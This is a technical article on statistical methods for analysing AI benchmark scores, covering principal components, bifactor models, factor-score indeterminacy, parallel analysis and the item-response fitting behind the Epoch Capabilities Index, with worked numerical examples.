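### Principal components and factor analysis

Many studies of benchmark data use principal component analysis instead of a factor model. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the scores that has the largest variance when the squared weights must add up to 1. Unlike factor analysis, which is designed to explain only the correlations between benchmarks, principal component analysis is meant to account for all the variance in the scores, including the variance unique to each benchmark.

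For the mathematics, coding and vision benchmarks, the first principal component accounts for 50% of the total variance, but *g* accounts for only 26%. The benchmarks' correlations with the component are 0.75, 0.72 and 0.65, well above their *g* loadings of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, because the component includes some of each benchmark's unique variance. Even with three unrelated benchmarks, the first component would account for a third of the variance.

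The "variance explained" by the first component overstates the common share, but by less as the number of benchmarks grows. If each benchmark has a common share of 25% and there are no clusters, the component accounts for 31% of the variance with 12 benchmarks and 27% with 44. The component is still satisfactory for scoring models, even with three benchmarks, where its reliability is 0.51, between that of the plain average and that of the best weights.

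*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on 60 language models and 44 tasks. It extracted eight dimensions with each method, and the corresponding rankings of models agreed only moderately, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.73. Several principal components each depended mainly on a single task, as can happen when a method includes variance unique to one task.

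Maimon and colleagues also compared their results with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The average of the eight factor scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with these ratings, compared with 0.28 for the corresponding average of principal components. But only 13 models had data for this comparison, and a plain average of the task scores had a higher correlation than either, at about 0.86. The result is therefore weak evidence for using factor scores as an overall ranking. Maimon and colleagues argue that human votes reflect only some of the skills they found. This is plausible, but it would also make the votes a poor standard for choosing between the methods.

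Kearns prefers factor models to principal components because factor models allow for measurement error, but criticises both methods for ignoring the size of the AI models. The main factor or component may largely reflect that size.

### The bifactor model

When benchmarks or questions come in clusters, a bifactor model includes the clusters explicitly. Each score depends on one general factor and one group factor:

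score = general loading × *g* + group loading × group factor + unique part

The group factors are uncorrelated with *g* and with one another. In the example with three clusters, benchmarks from different clusters correlate at 0.25, which can come only from *g*. Benchmarks in the same cluster correlate at 0.50, and the extra 0.25 comes from the group factor. A bifactor model can therefore separate these two sources of correlation, which the one-factor formula did not, provided the observer has assigned the benchmarks to the right clusters.

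A close alternative is the second-order model, in which *g* affects scores only through the group factors. For example, general capability would affect a coding benchmark score only by affecting coding ability. Unlike the bifactor model, the second-order model requires the ratio of general to group-specific variance to be the same for every benchmark within a cluster.

Hardy and colleagues tested six structures on individual questions from the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, with one group factor per benchmark. They measured how badly each structure fitted the correlations, using an index where lower is better, and how well it predicted answers held back from the fitting. They scored prediction as the chance that a structure ranked a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one.

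| Structure | Misfit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated factors | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Second-order | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Six correlated factors | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor with correlated group factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

Hardy and colleagues chose the bifactor model as the best balance of fit, prediction and simplicity. The most flexible structure fitted slightly better but predicted much worse, a sign of overfitting. The second-order model did almost as well as the bifactor model, so these results hardly rule it out. A more serious problem is that the flexible models still fitted well when Hardy and colleagues shuffled the questions at random among the benchmarks. Benchmark names are therefore only a partial guide to which questions share something beyond *g*.

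The choice of statistical model matters most near the top of the ranking. Hardy and colleagues' ranking by *g* correlated at 0.86 with the leaderboard's own. About 90% of the AI models in the leaderboard's top 1% were also in the top 10% by *g*, but only one was in the top 1%. Part of this difference arises because their estimates of *g* also adjusted for model size, training method and who submitted the model.

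Group factors are harder to estimate than *g* because fewer tests measure each one. In the example with 12 benchmarks in three clusters, the best estimate of *g* has a reliability of 0.67, compared with 0.52 for each group factor. Studies of mental illness show a similar gap. *The General Factor of Psychopathology (p)* reports correlations of 0.83 to 0.89 between the estimated and actual general factor, and of 0.65 to 0.80 for the group factors in bifactor models. A claim that an AI model has a special talent for coding therefore calls for more caution than a claim that it is generally strong.

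### Factor-score indeterminacy

Even if we knew every loading exactly, we could not work out each model's *g*. With three benchmarks, each model has three scores but four unknowns: *g* and the three unique parts.

In the three-benchmark example, *g* is the sum of the regression score, which has a variance of 0.52, and a remainder, which has a variance of 0.48 and is unrelated to any of the benchmarks. Reversing the sign of every model's remainder produces a different set of values for *g* with the same variance and the same correlation with each benchmark. Both sets fit the factor model perfectly, yet the correlation between them is only 0.52 − 0.48, or 0.04.

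Waller (2023), in *Breaking Our Silence on Factor Score Indeterminacy*, explains that any common factor model has infinitely many equally valid sets of factor scores. The statistician E. B. Wilson noticed the problem almost a century ago, but few textbooks mention it. Ward calculates the lowest possible correlation between two such sets as twice the reliability minus 1. If the common factor explains 25% of the variance in every benchmark and the benchmarks don't form clusters, this lowest correlation is 0 with three benchmarks and 0.60 with 12.

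Critics object that a factor this loosely defined may not be a definite quantity. If two nearly unrelated variables fit the definition of *g* equally well, a model could be well above average on one and below average on the other, and the benchmark results would give no reason to call either its "real" shared capability.

Romeijn and Williamson discuss the usual reply, from the statisticians David Bartholomew and Martin Knott, who recommend starting with a full probability model that includes a distribution for *g*. The scores then determine a single probability distribution for each AI model's *g*, which narrows as the number of benchmarks grows. If the new model is average at mathematics and vision, its distribution is centred 3.2 points above average and has a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Reversing the remainder moves *g* to the other side of the centre, and the distribution already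 allows for both possibilities.

That is a good answer for an observer who wants an estimate and an accurate margin of error, but it doesn't establish that *g* is a real ability with a meaning beyond the chosen benchmarks. New kinds of benchmark provide some evidence on that point. Suppose a fourth benchmark depends on the original *g* and shares nothing else with the first three. The version with reversed remainders would have almost no correlation with it, which would rule that version out. More benchmarks of the old kinds are less useful. With three clusters, reliability would be only 0.75 even with unlimited tests, and two equally valid versions of *g* could still have a correlation as low as 0.50.

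Another approach uses information from outside the tests. *Identification of Factor Scores by Regression with External Variables* (Yamashita, 2025) estimates the factor model together with a regression on external variables. This produces a unique set of factor scores if there are at least as many suitable external variables as factors. For AI models, the external variable might be success at paid work. But the *g* scores then depend partly on which external variable the analyst chooses.

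## How much of the variation in AI benchmark scores is shared

Researchers who fit factor models or principal components to real leaderboards mostly find that one dimension accounts for between half and four fifths of the variation in scores. The running example assumes only a quarter. Part of the gap is because the published percentages measure different things. A larger part is due to the choice of models, since general capability varies much more on a leaderboard that mixes old and new models, or small and large ones, than among close competitors.

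### One factor or several

The early studies disagreed about how many factors there are. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and described the results with three factors. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found one dominant factor. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) gives the average correlation between those 12 tests as 0.73. The dominant factor correlated at about 0.6 with the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count is the usual measure of a model's size.

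Kearns suspected that the main factor in both studies was largely a stand-in for model size, and tested this on 19 difficult reasoning tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. Correlations between individual pairs ranged from 0.11, for a sports task and a logic puzzle about liars, to 0.93, for two tasks that both require looking up attributes in a list. In a five-factor analysis, the first factor accounted for 72% of the common variance (the variance that all five factors explain together) and the next for 16%. When Kearns subtracted the score predicted by model size from each actual score, the average correlation fell to 0.48. Size therefore explains some of the correlation between tasks, but a model that outperforms others of its size on one task still tends to outperform them on the rest.

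Kearns also fitted a version in which size feeds directly into the factors. Its two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36% of the common variance, so no single factor dominated, and Kearns attributes this to the treatment of size. However, a version without size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%. Both versions used scores that Kearns had first rescaled with an S-shaped curve, and the rescaling seems to have split the dominant factor.

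Maimon and colleagues gave their eight factors names such as long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgment, and graduate-level reasoning. They don't claim that eight is the only correct number.

### Parallel analysis

Researchers can always extract another factor in a factor analysis, so they need a rule for when to stop. The usual rules are based on eigenvalues. If an analyst standardises 12 benchmarks, each has a variance of 1 and the total variance is 12. A principal component's eigenvalue is the amount of that total it accounts for. If the benchmarks were unrelated and the sample of models unlimited, every eigenvalue would be 1. In a limited sample, chance correlations push the largest ones above 1.

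Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965, measures how large eigenvalues get by chance. The analyst generates many tables of random numbers with the same dimensions as the real one and calculates the eigenvalues of each. A factor counts only if its eigenvalue in the real data is larger than, typically, 95% of the corresponding random ones.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) applied this rule to the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. The scores came from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on models from many developers. The rule gave one factor, which accounted for 75% of the total variance. Every benchmark had a correlation of more than 0.76 with the factor, so the factor accounted for at least 58% of the variance in each benchmark.

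Epoch AI ran a parallel analysis on the scores behind its capabilities index. The first component accounted for about half the variance, and all the benchmarks had positive weights on it. The second component was borderline by this test and separated Claude models from the rest. The five models with the highest scores on it were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI models, including GPT-5. The remaining components were no larger than those in random data.

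Kearns used the same rule and kept five factors, probably partly because of sample size. Parallel analysis keeps a factor only if it is larger than chance would produce. In a large sample, chance produces only very small factors, so even a small factor can be kept. Finding one factor in a small sample therefore means that the analyst could detect only one.

Maimon and colleagues used looser rules. They kept factors with eigenvalues above 1 and aimed for the factors to explain 85% of the variance together. They also required the factors to be uncorrelated, which, as Zhu points out, spreads a strong general factor over several others. Much the same data could therefore yield eight factors in one study and one in another.

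### What the general factor leaves unexplained

Hardy and colleagues analyzed almost 88 million answers that 4,287 models gave to individual questions. The six benchmarks contain more than 20,000 questions, too many for one factor model, so the researchers drew 400 small random sets of questions and fitted all six candidate structures to each. The bifactor model fitted significantly better than every simpler structure in every set.

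One of their measures of fit is 0 for a model that does no better than assuming all the questions are unrelated, and 1 for a perfect match. A model with six unrelated factors, one per benchmark, scored 0.31. A model with a single general factor scored 0.70, and adding the benchmark-specific factors raised this to 0.80. Most of the improvement came from allowing the benchmarks to share a factor. Psychologists usually look for at least 0.95, but Hardy and colleagues argue that the conventional cutoffs for such measures suit much smaller samples.

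The misfit includes correlations between questions, which the factors in a factor model should fully explain. If two AI models have the same general and benchmark-specific ability, knowing which of them got one question right should not help us guess which got another right. Hardy and colleagues tested pairs of questions and found associations that persisted under even the best-fitting structure. Two questions may overlap in content. The factor model may also omit a trait, such as a habit of giving answers in the wrong format, which would lower an AI model's scores on many unrelated questions.

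Either explanation is a problem for an observer. If questions share a formatting requirement, 500 of them provide less information than 500 independent questions would, and the usual formulas understate the error. If the requirement affects several benchmarks, the factor analysis may count formatting skill as part of *g*. Hardy and colleagues add that bifactor models of human data are known to exaggerate the general factor and absorb such leftover associations, but they know of no study testing whether this also happens with language models.

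Ranking models by *g* changed the leaderboard order most at the top. About 83% of pairs of models kept their order, but only one model in the leaderboard's top 1% stayed there, compared with 64% of the models in the bottom 1%. Random error alone would reshuffle both ends about equally, so something particular to the top is probably involved, such as tuning for these six benchmarks or the adjustments built into the estimates of *g*, like the one for model size.

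### Adjusting for release date

Zhu tried to measure how much of the general factor arises because newer models are better at everything, using the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. The leaderboard listed 548 configurations, some of which were the same model with different amounts of reasoning. Of these, 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks in the study. Four of the benchmarks were "economic" ones that imitate paid work, including Terminal-Bench and GDPval, in which judges compare outputs for professional tasks. The other eight covered academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions.

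Zhu fixed four hypotheses and their thresholds in advance. According to file records, the plan predates the data by 59 minutes, though Zhu concedes that such records are weaker evidence than a public registry.

Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. Parallel analysis, which compares eigenvalues with those from random data, supported one factor. The largest eigenvalue was 9.53, above the 1.79 that random data would rarely exceed, and the second was 0.91, below its cutoff of 1.57. Zhu still extracted three factors, because a single factor accounts for all of the common variance by definition. The first of the three accounted for 74.5% of the common variance.

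To adjust for release date, Zhu fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. Repeating the factor analysis on these remainders shows how much variation the benchmarks still share after the adjustment. The adjustment removes real progress along with any coincidental effect of release date, so it suits comparisons between models of the same age but not measurements of how far AI has advanced.

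Before the adjustment, release date explained about half the variance of the first factor's scores. After it, that factor's share of the common variance fell by 14.9 percentage points, to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to +32.7 points, so the data are compatible with no drop and with one twice as large as estimated. Zhu had predicted a drop of at least 15 points and reported that the prediction failed. The 15-point threshold came from a misreading of Kearns as showing that the treatment of size had lowered the first factor's share from 72% to 41%.

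The result also depends on which rows the table includes. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, 89 remained, the first factor's share before adjustment rose from 74.5% to 90.2%, and the drop after adjusting for date grew to 24.1 points. Removing seven near-duplicates changed the share by more than the date adjustment did in the full table. For the 58 models with a known amount of training computation, the drop was 16.5 points. Release date probably accounts for part of the first factor, since the two are closely related, but the drop is too unstable to show how much.

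### The held-out prediction test

Zhu also asked whether the economic benchmarks measure anything that the others don't. After the date adjustment, parallel analysis again gave one factor, so by the rule fixed in advance, the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks depended mainly on the same factor, but so did two other benchmarks, one for hard terminal tasks and one for broad knowledge.

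A prediction test suggested a different conclusion. Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11, using either their plain average or three factor scores. Each time, Zhu estimated the factors without the models whose scores were being predicted, so no information leaked into the test.

With ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the weights small to avoid overfitting, the plain average explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores and the three factors explained 81%. Using the factors instead of the average reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 in standardised units (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). The improvement was similar when Zhu removed near-duplicate models, and it grew to 0.059 with five factors. Another linear method gave nearly the same result.

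Two methods that combine many decision trees gave the opposite result. With three factors instead of the average, their squared error rose by 0.23 and 0.18, and predictions became worse for all four economic benchmarks. These methods also predicted less accurately than ridge regression when given only the average, and methods this flexible easily overfit with fewer than 100 models to learn from. The reversal is therefore weak evidence against additional factors. But the plan had not specified a prediction method, so the result favouring additional factors depends on a choice Zhu made later.

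Even under the linear methods, the test doesn't show that economic skill is distinct. The factors also improved predictions for seven of the eight other benchmarks, which suggests that a single average misses something about AI performance in general. The other three economic benchmarks stayed among the predictors when one was hidden, and Zhu did not test whether academic benchmarks alone could predict the whole economic group.

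The first factor alone explained only 11% of the variance in the hidden scores, far less than the plain average did. Zhu notes that these data only weakly determine the factor's direction, which may be the reason. The average is therefore the better choice for a single measure of general capability from these 12 benchmarks.

### Why the percentages are not comparable

| Source | Data | Share of the largest dimension | Percentage of what |
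|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | 19 tasks | 72% | Common variance, five factors |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks from 2023 onward | About 50% | Total variance, principal component |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% | Total variance, one factor |
| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 benchmarks | 74.5% | Common variance, three factors |
| Zhu | The same | 65% | Total variance, three factors |
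| Zhu | The same | 79.4% | Total variance, principal component |
| Zhu | 89 distinct models, 12 benchmarks | 90.2% | Common variance, three factors |

The 75% from Haznitrama and colleagues and the 74.5% from Zhu are different quantities, so one does not replicate the other, even though both come from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. In Zhu's data, the three factors account for 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32 of a total variance of 12. The first factor accounts for 74.5% of the 10.45 that the factors explain, but only 65% of the total. The table's figures for total variance are the closest to the common share in the running case, though principal components overstate it somewhat.

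Hardy and colleagues break down the variance in scores differently, attributing 43% to differences in difficulty between benchmarks and about 9% to the identity of the submitter. These percentages can't be compared with the others either, because factor analysts start by standardising each benchmark, which removes differences in difficulty.

The first factor's share of the common variance usually falls as the analyst keeps more factors, because the extra factors add to the total common variance. The number kept can depend on the retention rule. On Zhu's data, parallel analysis gave one factor, and a criterion that weighs fit against complexity gave four.

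**Missing scores.** Few models have scores on every benchmark. Epoch AI filled each gap with a weighted average of scores from the five most similar models. Such an average reflects what models have in common and little that is specific to the model with the missing score, so it probably raises the shared part of the variation. Zhu used only models that Artificial Analysis had tested on every benchmark, which limits the results to those models.

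Many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are modified copies or blends of a few base models. Hardy and colleagues warn that treating them as independent makes estimates look more precise than they are and biases the apparent structure toward the largest model families.

### The spread of the models

The greatest difference between studies is how widely their models vary in general capability. In the running case, the unique variance of a benchmark is 75 squared points, so

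common share = Var(*g*) / (Var(*g*) + 75)

Among contemporaries, *g* has a variance of 25 and the common share is 25/100, or 0.25. If the sample instead contains three equally large generations of models whose average *g* is about 17 points apart, the differences between generations add 200 to the variance of *g*. That variance becomes 225, and the common share rises to 225/300, or 0.75, even though the benchmark's questions are the same and task-specific skill and measurement error still contribute a variance of 75. Two such benchmarks would correlate at 0.75 across the three generations and at 0.25 within any one of them.

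Both figures are correct, but they apply to different comparisons. Most of the difference in score between two models picked at random from the whole period is likely to reflect general capability, whereas most of the difference between two models released in the same month is likely to be specific to the benchmark.

Real samples often span a very wide range of capability. Epoch AI cites METR's time-horizon measurements, which run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, a period short enough that some models rank differently on different benchmarks. Capability can still vary widely over a short period. In a larger sample from the same leaderboard, Zhu found two tiers of models with median release dates only six months apart. The newer tier averaged 37 on Artificial Analysis's overall index, compared with 14 for the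 older one.

Adjusting for release date should bring the common share of total variance closer to its value among models released around the same time. *g*'s share of the common variance is the wrong statistic for measuring this change. In the running example, *g* is the only factor, so it accounts for 100% of the common variance both before and after the adjustment, while its share of the total variance falls from 75% to 25%.

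Zhu's figures allow a rough estimate of the variance benchmarks would still share after removing the effect of release date. If all 12 benchmarks correlated equally, an eigenvalue of 9.53 would require a correlation of (9.53 − 1)/11, or about 0.78, which would also be each benchmark's common share. If release date explained half the variance of *g* and none of the unique variance, removing its effect would leave 0.39 from *g* and 0.22 from unique variance, a common share of about 0.63.

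That is still far above 0.25. However, models released on the same day range from small, cheap ones to a developer's best, and adjusting for date doesn't remove this variation. The common share is presumably lower among leading models that compete directly. Krakauer's average correlation of 0.43 for recent models also suggests a lower share, although it comes from only four benchmarks. The running case's 0.25 may well be too low for today's leading models, but 0.75 is almost certainly too high.

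A wide spread can also hide other abilities. In the earlier example of 12 benchmarks in three clusters, *g* and the skill shared within a cluster each contribute 25 squared points, and the remaining 50 are unique to each benchmark. Among contemporaries, the largest eigenvalue is 4.5, and the next two, which reflect the clusters, are 1.5 each. With 96 models, the cutoff for the second eigenvalue is about 1.57, so whether parallel analysis detected the clusters would depend on luck.

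If *g* has a variance of 225 instead, the largest eigenvalue rises to 9.5, almost exactly what Zhu observed, and the two cluster eigenvalues fall to 0.5. Parallel analysis would clearly indicate a single factor, even though the cluster skills matter as much as *g* when we compare models of the same generation. The cluster skills vary as much as before, but *g* now accounts for so much of the total variance that their eigenvalues fall below the cutoff. This may partly explain why parallel analysis found one factor in Zhu's data while additional factors still improved linear predictions.

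### What a dominant factor proves

Whenever all the benchmarks in a table correlate positively, every benchmark has a positive weight on the first component. The size of that component mostly reflects how strong the correlations are, so a large one is not evidence, beyond the correlations themselves, that AI models have a single underlying ability.

Epoch AI's "deep" world, with one underlying ability, and its "contingent" world, with separate abilities that developers improve together, can produce exactly the same correlations. We can write the contingent world as

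ability at a task = developer's overall effort + a part specific to the task

This is the component model with effort in place of *g*. If effort varies as much as *g* does, every correlation, eigenvalue and factor loading is the same.

In the deep world, a high *g* suggests that a model will also do well at work nobody has built a test for, whereas in the contingent world it suggests this only for tasks that developers have worked on. Epoch AI describes the contingent world as one where developers must pay for every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark. AlphaGo, which played Go better than any human but could do nothing else, resembles the contingent world. Early large language models are closer to the deep world, because they were trained only to predict the next word of web text and still overtook specialised systems on many language tasks.

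In 1916, the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson objected that the pattern of correlations Spearman took as evidence for a general factor could also arise without one. He used dice to generate artificial scores for tests that each drew on many small, unrelated abilities, some of which other tests also drew on. This overlap was enough to produce the pattern.

This account also fits the running case. Suppose models have 1,000 small, unrelated skills, and each benchmark draws on a random 28% of them. Any two benchmarks then share about 28% of their skills. If a benchmark's skills contribute 89 squared points of variance, the skills it shares with another benchmark contribute 28% of that, or about 25. Measurement error adds 11, so the total variance is 100 and the correlation is 0.25, as before. Here *g* is the total of the 1,000 skills, which is a sensible summary of a model and useful for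 prediction but doesn't cause anything.

In Thomson's account, no factor links the skills themselves. In the contingent world, developers' effort links them, because a developer that improves one tends to improve the others. Both could be true at once. A developer could also raise many small skills together by training a larger model on more varied text, and the result would look very much like the deep world.

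Hardy and colleagues provide some evidence for distinguishing these explanations by relating each factor to the size and training of the models. A tenfold increase in parameters was very consistently associated with a rise of about one unit in *g*. Model size had little effect on most of the benchmark-specific factors, except the one for MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test. Increasing size therefore seems to raise scores on nearly all benchmarks together, as we would expect in the deep world.

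Models with instruction tuning, which trains a model to do what users ask, were 1.8 units higher on the factor specific to IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, but slightly lower on *g*. They also seemed to be lower on the factor specific to a benchmark of story-based reasoning, though that estimate was much less stable. Some abilities can evidently be improved separately, perhaps at the expense of others. Hardy and colleagues caution that these relations come from observational data and may not be causal. Developers that tune their models for instructions may also differ in other ways.

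Epoch AI suggests a more direct test, which is to check whether scores follow general capability on a benchmark that measures something unusual and whose questions have not leaked into training data. Haznitrama and colleagues did something similar by adapting three tests that neuropsychologists use on people: completing a pattern in a matrix, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across 10 models, the combined score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, which fits the deep world.

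But the picture version of the matrix test had a correlation of only 0.09 with the same average. With at most 10 models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this is only a hint of an ability that general capability doesn't cover. The test is also hard to interpret because puzzles that are unusual for a benchmark may be common in training data. Developers rarely publish what their models have trained on, so outsiders can't be sure which tasks are new to the models.

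## Comparing models that took different benchmarks

Zhu had to drop more than four fifths of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard to get a table with no missing scores. This approach would not help someone comparing a model from 2023 with one from 2026, because newer models usually take newer tests and the two may share no benchmark. Item response models avoid this problem by estimating the difficulty of every test and the ability of every test-taker together. Educational testers developed them to compare students who had sat different exams.

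### Linking models through shared benchmarks

In an item response model, a model's expected score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

This is an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty has an expected score of 50%. Turning the formula around gives the gap that a score implies:

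capability − difficulty = ln(score / (1 − score)) / slope

Suppose benchmarks P and Q both have a slope of 0.1, and three models have these scores:

| Model | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 40% | – |
| Middle | 80% | 30% |
| New | – | 60% |

The old model is 4.1 points below P's difficulty and the middle model is 13.9 points above it, so the middle model leads the old one by about 18 points. The middle model is 8.5 points below Q's difficulty and the new model is 4.1 points above it, so the new model leads the middle one by about 12.5 points. The new model is therefore about 30 points more capable than the old one, although they took no test in common. Q is also about 22 points harder than P.

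The chain depends on the middle model. If that model had been unusually good at Q for its overall capability, and had scored 45% there instead of 30%, the estimated gap between the old and new models would have fallen from 30 points to 24, even though their own scores stayed the same. Using several linking models would average out such benchmark-specific strengths, as long as the strengths were unrelated. In practice the slopes are also unknown, so linking two benchmarks directly requires at least two models that took both.

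### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies this formula to whole benchmarks. Each AI model has a capability *C*, which is its index value, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*.

According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the fit covers 59 benchmarks and gives index values for 264 models. Before the fit, Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice tests so that random guessing scores zero. It also stretches the scale of benchmarks with known errors, such as the first version of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In that version, 43% of the problems in the three easier tiers were faulty. If a model was tested at several settings, Epoch AI takes the highest score for each benchmark to capture the upper end of what the model can do, but this also favours lucky runs. With the running case's measurement error of 3.3 points, the higher of two scores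 from equally good settings would be about 1.9 points too high on average.

A benchmark's slope determines how much we can infer from a score about a model's capability. Epoch AI compares ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) | WeirdML (slope 0.08) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at index 140 | 25% | 39% |
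| Expected score at index 145 | 48% | 49% |
| Expected score at index 150 | 72% | 59% |
| Index points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 13 | about 35 |

A model that scores 72% on ARC-AGI is 4.5 points above the benchmark's difficulty, because ln(0.72/0.28) is 0.94, and 0.94 divided by 0.21 is 4.5. Its index is therefore about 150. The same score on WeirdML would imply an index of 157.

Actual scores scatter around these curves. Epoch AI describes the scatter with a Beta distribution, which can only produce values between 0 and 1. For an expected score *p*, its standard deviation is

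standard deviation = 2*σ* √(*p*(1 − *p*))

where *σ* is the benchmark's noise at an expected score of 50%. Epoch AI estimates *σ* separately for each benchmark. The two parameters of the distribution are *pκ* and (1 − *p*)*κ*, with *κ* = (1 − 4*σ*²)/(4*σ*²). If *σ* is 0.10, *κ* is 24, and scores typically miss by 10 percentage points in the middle of the scale but by only 4.4 when the expected score is 95%. Since a Beta distribution cannot produce exactly 0 or 1, Epoch AI first moves such scores to 0.001 or 0.999.

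We can use that noise to work out how precisely one score measures capability. At the middle of the curve, one index point changes the expected score by *α*/4, which is 5.25 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 2 on WeirdML. A typical miss of 10 percentage points therefore corresponds to an error of about 1.9 index points on ARC-AGI and 5 on WeirdML. The best combination of the two estimates gives ARC-AGI about seven times the weight of WeirdML. In factor-model terms, *α*/4 is the loading and *σ*² is the unique variance.

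Published index values are more precise than this because they combine many scores. Under the method it used until late 2026, Epoch AI put OpenAI's o3 at 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5. At a noise of 0.10, an interval that narrow would require about four mid-scale scores on benchmarks as steep as ARC-AGI, or 27 on benchmarks as shallow as WeirdML. However, Epoch AI notes that models reach the top of a steep benchmark quickly, while a shallow one separates models over a wider range.

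### Priors, anchors and the inclusion rule

Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry of Epoch AI announced the switch to a Bayesian model in November 2026. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution of values considered plausible before seeing the data, and updates it with the scores. This gives a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty, slope and noise level. An AI model's published index is the average of its plausible capability values, and the interval contains the middle 90%.

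The priors on capability and difficulty are flat, so every value from −50 to 50 on an internal scale starts out equally plausible. The priors on slopes and noise levels are hierarchical, which means the analysis also estimates from all the benchmarks how much these quantities usually vary. A benchmark with few scores then gets a slope and noise level closer to the typical ones. The prior for the typical noise level is centred on 0.10, the value in the example above.

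The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all expected scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets two anchor models by definition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The anchors have no margin of error, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. If special skills or luck inflated GPT-5's estimated lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 10%, the gaps between other models would come out about 9% too small.

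A model enters the index only if at least four of its scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9 after rescaling. Epoch AI's earlier rule required four scores of any size. The change makes sense because a score close to 0 or 1 is weak evidence of how far the model's capability is from the benchmark's difficulty. Once a model qualifies, all its scores count, including the extreme ones.

Álvarez and Barry give direct comparison of models as one reason for the switch. The software produces thousands of complete sets of plausible values, and an analyst can count the sets in which one model ranks above another. This is more accurate than checking whether two intervals overlap. If both models took a benchmark whose difficulty is uncertain, an error in that difficulty would move both estimates in the same direction and have little effect on the gap between them.

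### The 2025 version

The index grew out of work by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted the same curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These were only about a fifth of the possible scores, and the analysis had 253 unknowns, which left roughly five scores per unknown.

| | Ho and colleagues | Current index |
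|---|---|---|
| Method | Least squares, with a small penalty on large values | Bayesian |
| Noise | The same for all benchmarks and score levels | Different for each benchmark, smaller near 0 and 1 |
| Scale | WinoGrande, a commonsense test, has difficulty 0 and slope 1 | Two anchor models |
| Margin of error | The change that worsens the fit by 5% | Interval with 90% probability |

Least squares chooses the values that minimize the sum of the squared differences between actual and predicted scores. It counts a 10-point miss the same on a noisy benchmark as on a precise one. The 5% rule for the margin of error is also arbitrary, because it doesn't correspond to a probability.

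Ho and colleagues compared curves using tenfold cross-validation, repeatedly hiding a tenth of the scores and predicting them from the rest. They report that the S-shaped curve explained 86% of the variance, with a mean squared error of 0.0098, or a typical error of about 10 percentage points. The percentage is high partly because benchmarks differ in difficulty, so even a fit that matched only each benchmark's average would explain some of the variance.

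The fit explained an average of 71% of the variance within a benchmark that had more than 25 scores, and 81% within one that had more than 40. These figures are similar to the shares of total variance in the factor studies, probably for the same reason, since the sample runs from the models of early 2023 to GPT-5.

On SWE-bench Verified, the software-engineering test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability estimate predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that the two developers optimise for different things. The pattern also fits Epoch AI's earlier finding that the second dimension in its data separates Claude models from other models.

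### Where task-specific skill goes

The index formula has no term for task-specific skill. If a model is unusually good at one benchmark, it scores above the curve, and the analysis treats the excess as noise. A *σ* of 0.10 is the spread expected from a test with only 25 right-or-wrong questions. Many benchmarks have hundreds of questions, so most of the noise at that level must come from something else, such as lasting skill or differences in test set-up. In the running case, the noise would have a variance of 75 squared points, 64 of them from task-specific skill, which gives a standard deviation of 8.7 points.

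This is harmless if the skills are unrelated, since the Beta model treats the noise in each score as independent. But Claude models' scores on coding benchmarks probably tend to deviate from the model's predictions in the same direction.

In the earlier example with clusters, each benchmark had a variance of 25 squared points from skill common to its cluster and 50 from skill unique to itself. Suppose a model has scores on four coding benchmarks. An analyst who assumes independence gets an error variance of 75/4, or 18.75, for the average score. The correct variance is 25 + 50/4, or 37.5, so the interval should be 1.4 times as wide. With 12 coding benchmarks, it should be 2.2 times as wide.

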